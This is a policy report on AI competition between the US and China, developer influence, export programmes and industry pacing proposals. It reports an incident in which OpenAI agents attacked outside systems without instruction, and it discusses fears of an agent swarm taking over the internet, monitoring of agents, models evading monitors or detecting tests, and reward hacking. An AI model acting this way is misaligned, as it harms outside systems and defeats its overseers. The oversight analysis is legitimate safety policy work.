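Less copying could also make Chinese developers more original. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make Claude hard to overtake.

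Developers can partly avoid the trade-off between preventing copying and allowing monitoring. They could keep weights, detailed reasoning and training recipes secret, since these help a copier, but publish test scores, rates of progress and serious incidents, which help an observer. Government evaluators could examine unreleased models under confidentiality rules. A published score can still encourage a rival by showing that something is possible, but it reveals much less than the method would.

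## Measuring and limiting influence

A developer gains influence when people come to rely on its AI and would find it hard to stop using it. A rival that is short of chips and cut off from other companies' models can still gain influence with the models it has. Influence is harder to measure than capability, because most available figures count activity, such as downloads or lobbying payments, and few show what users would lose if the supplier withdrew.

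### How capability becomes influence

A good model attracts customers, who then connect it to their files, adjust their instructions until its answers are reliable, and train their staff to use it. They would have to redo much of this if they switched to a cheaper model. Many people use the default model instead of choosing one. According to ClickOrlando (2026), Microsoft found that DeepSeek tended to be popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies.

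A company that runs data centres abroad gives its own government some influence there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. Those companies must obey American law wherever their machines are, although a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control of it.

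Technical standards can also make it hard for users to switch to another supplier. Nvidia owns CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips, and code written for CUDA needs extra work to run on other chips. Chan told Congress that Huawei has made its latest chips more compatible with CUDA, so that Chinese developers can switch more easily. An open standard gives its author less power. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software, but its competitors adopted it too, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to an independent foundation.

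Governments and armed forces can also become dependent on an AI developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following February the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. In March a federal judge suspended the order while Anthropic's lawsuit went ahead. The Pentagon needed time to replace Claude, which gave Anthropic some influence, but a company that depends on government approval is also vulnerable.

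Developers try to influence AI regulation through political spending. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta, a much larger company with many other interests, spent about $26 million. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

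Sales pay for more chips, which help a developer build better models and win more customers. The largest American technology companies are spending an amount equal to roughly 2 percent of US GDP on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Much of that money comes from older businesses such as advertising and cloud computing, so a company can start this cycle before its AI makes a profit.

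### What the figures count

| Measure | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight downloads | Which models developers try | How much anybody uses them |
| New models built on a base model | What developers choose to build on | Whether the new models have users |
| Text processed | Real use on one service | Use everywhere else |
| Compute owned or operated | Capacity to serve customers | Who rents the chips |
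| Share of customers' spending | Commercial success | Free models and the cost of leaving |
| Products that support a standard | How widely it has spread | Whether its owner can exclude anyone |
| Lobbying and election spending | Payments that the law makes public | Hidden donations, and whether the money worked |
| Time needed to replace a supplier | Dependence | Little, but almost nobody publishes it |

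Downloads are the most quoted measure of Chinese influence. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China's share had nearly doubled in a year, from 29 to 56 percent.

However, Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. It also counts only one download when a company downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. When Lambert and Brand compared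 models only with others of similar size, one OpenAI model and one Nvidia model did 17 to 20 times as well as their benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of its own.

The totals also depend on which models are included. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far that year. Alibaba's figure is about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Lambert and Brand also left out image generators and several other kinds of model. Alibaba clearly leads, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

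Lambert and Brand found a similar pattern in other data. By February, developers were building 70 percent of new derivative models on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models processed 73 percent of the open-model text in January. The OpenRouter figure measures real use, but it covers only the ten most popular open models on one service and leaves out closed models, where American companies lead. If open models accounted for a quarter of all AI use, a 73 percent share of that would be about 18 percent of the total.

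Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, according to The Decoder. It also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company measures AI use with anonymous data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. Those adjustments probably matter most where people mainly use phones. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek. A large market share in Belarus or Cuba may represent few users, since few people there use AI.

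Figures for compute are more reliable because chips are easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But its ownership figures for China leave out chips rented abroad.

For companies, competition authorities often start with market shares. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and relied partly on a survey, so these figures are rough. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares:

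40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

The remaining companies would add at most 144 points. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and usually presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. A merger of OpenAI and Google's AI business would add 2 × 27 × 21 = 1,134 points.

Market share still does not show how hard it is to leave. A better measure would be

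work lost = share of work that depends on the supplier × time needed to replace it.

Suppose one agency uses a model for 60 percent of its work and would need six months to replace it. It could lose the equivalent of 3.6 months' work. Another agency uses a model for 90 percent of its work but can switch within a week, so it would lose about six days' work. The first agency's supplier has much more influence despite its smaller share. Governments could collect such figures by making departments practise switching models.

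### Refusing a sale or making a better offer

A government can limit a rival's influence by withholding its own products from buyers who help the rival, or by keeping the rival's products out. Australia, Germany and the United States, for example, have sought to limit the use of DeepSeek. A government can also try to make other countries a better offer than the rival does.

The American AI Exports Program takes the second approach. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025, and the administration now calls it the American SI Exports Program, after its preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), the packages must exclude Chinese technology at every important level.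 To be sure of meeting the rule on American content, a package should get at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, from the United States.

The programme attracted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American diplomats will promote the groups' packages abroad, and the groups will get faster export reviews and help seeking federal finance. A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole package.

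The numbers of applications and approved groups measure activity rather than influence, since neither requires a foreign customer to buy anything. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) makes the central criticism that the government may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The Commerce Department favours proposals for markets where American support could sway a choice between American and Chinese suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The department could test the programme by counting buyers who had a serious Chinese offer and chose the American one.

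The United States also attaches conditions to some sales. Under an agreement announced in November, Qatar can receive up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for American companies' data centres in the country. American companies would therefore still operate most of the chips if relations between Qatar and the United States broke down. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the agreement includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department will monitor compliance.

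China's offer comes with fewer conditions. DeepSeek's model is free to download, modify and sell, and its chatbot is free too. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's spread in Africa partly to partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder. This gives Alibaba little direct power over Singapore unless the country comes to rely on new versions of Qwen.

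China can exert more control through hardware and cloud services. Fierce Network's *China’s cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* ranks Alibaba as the world's fourth-largest cloud provider and predicts that the main contests will be in the Middle East, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. A customer that keeps its data and software in Alibaba's cloud would find it much harder to leave than one that has only downloaded a model.

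### Malaysia between two suppliers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The government wants that investment and the growth it brings, and prefers not to take sides.

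In May 2025, Malaysian deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale, and would use them to run models such as DeepSeek. The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the announcement as a reason to repeal a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to much of the world, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks argued that if the United States refused to sell chips to these buyers, they would turn to Huawei.

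Teo's office soon retracted the remarks. Malaysia's trade ministry said the government had no part in the project and stressed the country's neutrality, as Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called Malaysia "fiercely independent", according to Domino Theory.

The project was also small. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* describes a private plan for 3,000 Huawei chips, with $60 million to deploy them. Free Malaysia Today describes the 3,000 units as servers, but the budget works out to $20,000 per unit, which is more plausible for single chips. By comparison, HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba asked the United States to allow more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and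 Thailand, and that it refused.

China therefore seems to matter to Malaysia's data centres more as a customer than as a supplier. Several sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with most of the country's data centres. But a source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said that ByteDance's TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of DayOne's bookings and did not use them for AI. A Johor official did not know how much of the state's capacity was leased to Chinese firms barred by the United States. Without better records, Malaysia cannot easily tell how dependent it is on these firms.

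When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, Malaysia quickly told data centre operators not to serve Megaspeed and the other firms on the new American blacklist. Trade Minister Johari Ghani said companies unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia. Malaysia had good reason to comply. It needs American chips, and the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

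CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in a bad case complying with the rules could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is modest for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter, but the data centre industry could suffer much more. Some lenders have paused new deals, and a former project manager thinks up to half the capacity already under contract in South-east Asia may never be built. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, wants South-east Asian countries to negotiate with Washington together.

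Refusal worked in Malaysia because nobody else could supply enough advanced chips. It would work less well if Huawei could offer hundreds of thousands, and it has given Malaysia a reason to want another supplier. The United States could make other suppliers less attractive by telling Malaysian operators clearly which customers they can serve and by licensing chips for them quickly.

### Limits on one company

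Governments can use competition law to limit developers at home, but AI companies can often cooperate closely without merging. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year and decided in March 2025 that Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it, so the merger rules did not apply. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its chief executive, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, without buying the company. Regulators who want to catch such deals would have to review large licences, investments and group hirings as well as takeovers.

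Courts and regulators have had more success limiting exclusive arrangements. In September 2025 a US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. Google may still pay phone makers to install these products, and the judge refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and Meta later offered to admit them in Europe for a fee. These rulings kept distribution open to competitors without making anyone's models worse.

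Governments can also use their own purchases to avoid depending on one developer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. The low price saved money, but an agency may find it hard to switch once the price rises. Buying from several companies helps only if the alternatives are ready. The Pentagon had contracts with four developers and was still given six months to replace one of them.

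Portability rules are meant to make switching easier. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans them from charging for the switch. Customers can move their data, but they may still have to rewrite their instructions and test the new model from the beginning.

None of these measures covers a model that a developer uses only internally. IFP warns that automated AI research could widen the gap between a company's private models and the ones it sells. The company might then gain a large economic advantage, or become much better than everyone else at hacking or persuasion, before it sold the new model to anyone. IFP calls this risk speculative. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Those summaries are confidential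 and cover catastrophic risks, so they would not necessarily reveal a growing commercial advantage. A regulator worried about concentrated power would also want to know how far the company's best internal model is ahead of its public one, and what the company uses the internal model for.

### Whether influence can stay limited as capability grows

Nvidia's experience in China shows that a company can become more capable while losing influence. Its chips have improved greatly since 2023, but its share of China's AI chip market fell from at least 90 percent to less than 60 percent by 2025, as Chinese chipmakers took nearly 41 percent, according to Chan. American export limits caused much of this shift.

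Limiting a single developer's influence at home is harder if its model is much better than the alternatives. A ban on exclusive contracts allows customers to leave, but they may not want to. The limits work best while several developers have models of similar quality. Meta's Llama models were once the usual starting point for open-weight work, and at their peak in August 2024 they were the base for 44 percent of new derivatives. By February 2026 the figure was 11 percent, because developers could easily switch to Qwen. If one company automated its research and moved far ahead, customers who could switch easily would mostly switch to that company.

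Blocking a foreign rival can also strengthen the leading company at home. Suppose one American developer has 40 percent of a market, another has 20 percent and a Chinese developer has 40 percent. If a government bans the Chinese developer and its customers split between the other two in proportion to their size, the leader's share rises to 67 percent.

The American export programme could have a similar effect. Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead its 33 groups, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Stan adds that the government reportedly plans to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as national champions. A government that depends on a few companies to compete with China may be reluctant to enforce competition law against them. The government could reduce this risk by giving export support only to packages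 that let the buyer replace one company's model with another's.

Chan suggests that the US government could pay American developers to release better open-weight models. These would compete with Qwen and DeepSeek abroad, and American customers could use them instead of the largest companies' closed models. Chinese developers could download them too, so the policy would limit China's influence but also help its capability somewhat.

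## Limits that AI companies agree among themselves

Governments impose most of the limits on chips, copying and influence. In 2026 people at the leading American AI companies began to propose limits that would bind the companies themselves. By early December the companies had signed promises about internal controls and audits, but they had not agreed to slow down.

### From a letter to an accord

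In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. IFP finds some empirical support for the letter's claim that companies are close to fully automating this research. The claims that automation would pose serious risks and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments.

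On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be much more useful.

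Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would do less to slow progress, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

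According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown. On September 29 he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

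The accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent auditor assesses it, and a committee of independent directors oversees everything. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31.

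Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit could be much stricter than another's. The promises are voluntary, but a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might still get into legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices.

| Step | Status | Would it limit the pace? |
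|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Each company's own commitment | No, but they could help to check a limit |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Voluntary promises by six companies | No |
| Amodei's principles for legislation, November | Proposal | Yes |
| Perplexity limits from OpenAI's chief scientist, November 22 | Proposal | Yes |
| Reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, December 4 | Proposal | Partly, by delaying the use of new models in research |

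Even Amodei's call does not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. The company told investors in a filing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Mowshowitz. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

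### Perplexity as a speed limit

Any limit on pace needs a measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also disclosed years of internal results. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and just before each one the model gives the token that actually follows a probability of 80, 50, 20 and 50 percent. Then

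log-perplexity = −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80.

The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

OpenAI calculates this for a sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The table lists the levels at which Pachocki says new abilities appeared. The middle column converts each level into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

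| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

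Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal does not specify exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes.

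A limit on perplexity would have a clear advantage over a limit on training compute, because it would also catch a developer that had found a better pretraining algorithm. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Setting the limit at 0.70 would therefore be an educated guess about where the next unexpected abilities would appear.

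Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. One remedy is to measure bits per byte:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token).

A model that scores 0.80 nats per token on tokens averaging four bytes needs 0.29 bits per byte of text. A model that scores 0.65 on tokens averaging three bytes is slightly worse despite its lower score, because it needs 0.31 bits per byte. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz.

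Some text is impossible to predict, so a model's loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. A rule that allowed the same reduction in loss every year would therefore permit faster and faster gains in capability.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 and published the loss curves of successive Claude models. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but argued that loss alone makes a poor limit, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports these figures from the reply:

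| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 followed the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost equal losses.

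The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. It relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the institute. The two agree closely for GPT-4o, at least, which Epoch AI scores at 128.8 points, with a range of 124 to 131 that includes Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's own graph also supports the larger point. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the institute's index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

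Kaplan also warned that developers could easily manipulate their loss. For example, a company could leave certain kinds of code out of its training data, so that its model predicted OpenAI's sample badly but was otherwise just as capable. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat for high scores. Anthropic's larger recent models have scored slightly better than its smaller ones on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 against 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (lower is better). But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to trust.

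The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki listed the fact that loss omits reasoning as a weakness and wanted to use other measurements too. Kaplan accepted that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Loss therefore seems useful as a warning sign but unsuitable as the only limit.

Kaplan would combine several measures:

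- benchmarks that test models after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up research
- outside auditors based inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor.

Only the delay would itself slow a developer down. If a new generation of models normally takes four months to develop, and work on it cannot begin until the previous model has waited one month, progress slows by a fifth. If a generation takes one month, the same delay halves the pace. The delay would therefore slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, though a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

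### Evaluators inside the companies

Under Amodei's proposal, outside evaluators would have ongoing access to an AI company, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Such evaluators could make a limit much harder to evade. They could measure a model's loss themselves, see what data it was trained on, and check internal records for when researchers began using it. Outsiders usually can't do any of this before a model's release.

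METR's review of Anthropic shows some of what inside access can reveal. METR interviewed staff and had about 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, the data included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute spent on each, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and concluded that the public one understated how quickly progress was accelerating, Chan and Huamani report. The unreleased models were essential evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed.

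However, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs the company's permission to do them. Anthropic says this review was separate from its embedded evaluators, who have since started work. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same full access as an employee, because both want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless somebody can act on a bad result.

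### What Anthropic publishes and competitors learn

In September Anthropic proposed three measures of how AI is changing AI development and published its first results. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports the figures.

The first measure is the share of research that AI leads. Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and contributes to more than 90 percent. A rise in the share it leads would suggest that people were losing direct control of the work. But that share depends on what counts as leading a project, so companies would need a common definition before their figures could be compared.

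The second is how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents that were working at the same time. It tracks how much of their activity its monitors cover, how quickly the monitors react and how often they refer a case for further review. The monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. This low rate could mean the agents rarely misbehave, or the monitors miss a lot of misbehavior. Evaluators could find out which by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

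The third is how the company divides its computing power. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted 6 percent of its research and development compute to safety. A single week may be unrepresentative, and the figure depends heavily on which projects the company counts as safety work. The share can also stay the same while capability research grows rapidly. If total research and development compute doubled and safety still got 6 percent, the compute for everything else would double too.

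Competitors can learn something from all these figures. Claude's 26 percent shows that AI can already lead a good deal of research, which may encourage them to try the same. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its loss would show competitors more clearly where it stands. But competitors can't learn from either figure how to achieve the result. Chan and Huamani report that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, used this distinction to defend the redactions in METR's report, saying that the exact causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster.

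Disclosure can also make further disclosure easier. After OpenAI published its losses, Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, argued that such numbers could not be very commercially sensitive and that Anthropic should release its own. Mowshowitz thought securities law might keep Anthropic silent until December 14 because it had just gone public, but Kaplan published the Claude curves on December 4.

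### Pacing as an if-then rule

IFP proposes a version of pacing that would not slow anything down at first. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications, making AI safer, or strengthening society's defences.

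For example, suppose a company uses 40 percent of its chips for automated research when it crosses a threshold. It might cut that to 20 percent and divide the rest between customers and safety research. The chips would stay in use, and IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

An if-then rule is attractive because people can support it for different reasons. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research should expect the rule to impose almost no burden, while someone who fears it will gets a response prepared in advance. But they still have to agree on the threshold, and IFP leaves open which activities to include and how the government should influence where the resources go. If capability grows exponentially, the company may also pass the threshold before officials finish measuring its capability.

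### Cheating and staying outside

Suppose two companies agree to slow down, and the agreement is worth 3 points a month to each. A company that secretly speeds up gets 5 points a month until someone notices. The agreement then collapses, and both companies get 1 point a month. If the agreement had a year left and evaluators catch the cheating after one month, the cheating company first gains 2 points compared with complying, then loses 22. If they take seven months, it gains 14 and loses only 10.

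Evaluators therefore have to be quick as well as thorough. But as with cheating on a treaty, the later losses would not deter a company that expected a permanent lead. A company could also follow the wording of an agreement while defeating its purpose, for instance by using more reinforcement learning when the agreement limits pretraining.

Another problem is that the accord covers six companies but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. According to Alberto, China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

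An American lead gives American companies some room to slow down even if Chinese developers don't. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep their present pace while American companies halve theirs, they would catch up in 16 months. With a lead of only three months, it would take six. It might take longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, which would also be improving more slowly. Amodei believes that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, but his plan also relies on strict export controls.

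### The antitrust problem

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since customers usually lose when companies stop competing. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, but a signed limit on the rate of progress would be much easier to challenge.

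Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably compare monitoring methods or report incidents to each other without much legal risk, but a shared cap on development directly limits competition.

Regulators could instead issue guidance on which discussions they consider acceptable. The guidance would not exempt companies from the law or bind the courts, so customers could still sue. A law that set the limit would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying it instead of making an agreement with their competitors.

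## Whether gains can be detected in time

Every limit described so far works only if somebody notices a rival's gain while there is still time to act on it. Warning time is the interval between the first detectable sign of a gain and the point at which a response comes too late. A response arrives in time if

time to detect + time to assess + time to decide + time to take effect < warning time.

Governments can easily overlook the last of these. After a government blocks chip sales, for instance, the rival may not run short for months.

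### How quickly a lag closes

Suppose a rival is L months behind the leader, measured at the leader's current pace, and begins to advance a times as fast as the leader. Each month it covers a months' worth of the leader's progress while the leader covers one, so the gap shrinks by a − 1 months. The rival catches up after

L ÷ (a − 1) months.

IFP estimates that Chinese developers lag by eight months. They would close that gap in eight months if they progressed at twice the leader's speed, and in four months at three times the leader's speed. If a rival is L months behind and speeds up to a times the leader's speed, and observers take d months to notice, they have L ÷ (a − 1) − d months left before the rival catches up.

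| Rival's speed relative to the leader | Months to close an 8-month lag | Left after a 3-month delay | Months to close a 4-month lag | Left after a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 27 | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 times | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 times | 4 | 1 | 2 | None |

Some governments would face an earlier deadline. If the leader already has a dangerous ability, the deadline is when the rival reaches the leader's present level, which happens before the rival catches up. That takes L ÷ a months, or four months for an eight-month lag at double speed.

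### Two timetables

A new data centre gives much more warning than a research advance that runs on chips the rival already has. The table compares the two, using published durations where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

| | New data centre | Research advance on existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 23 months: 20 to build, 3 to train a model | 5 months: 8 to catch up at double speed, less 3 before release |
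| Detect | 3 months (assumed, with quarterly satellite images) | 1 month |
| Assess | 2 months (assumed) | 2.5 months |
| Decide | 6 months (assumed) | 6 months (assumed) |
| Take effect | 3 months | 3 months |
| Time to spare | 9 months | None: 7.5 months late |

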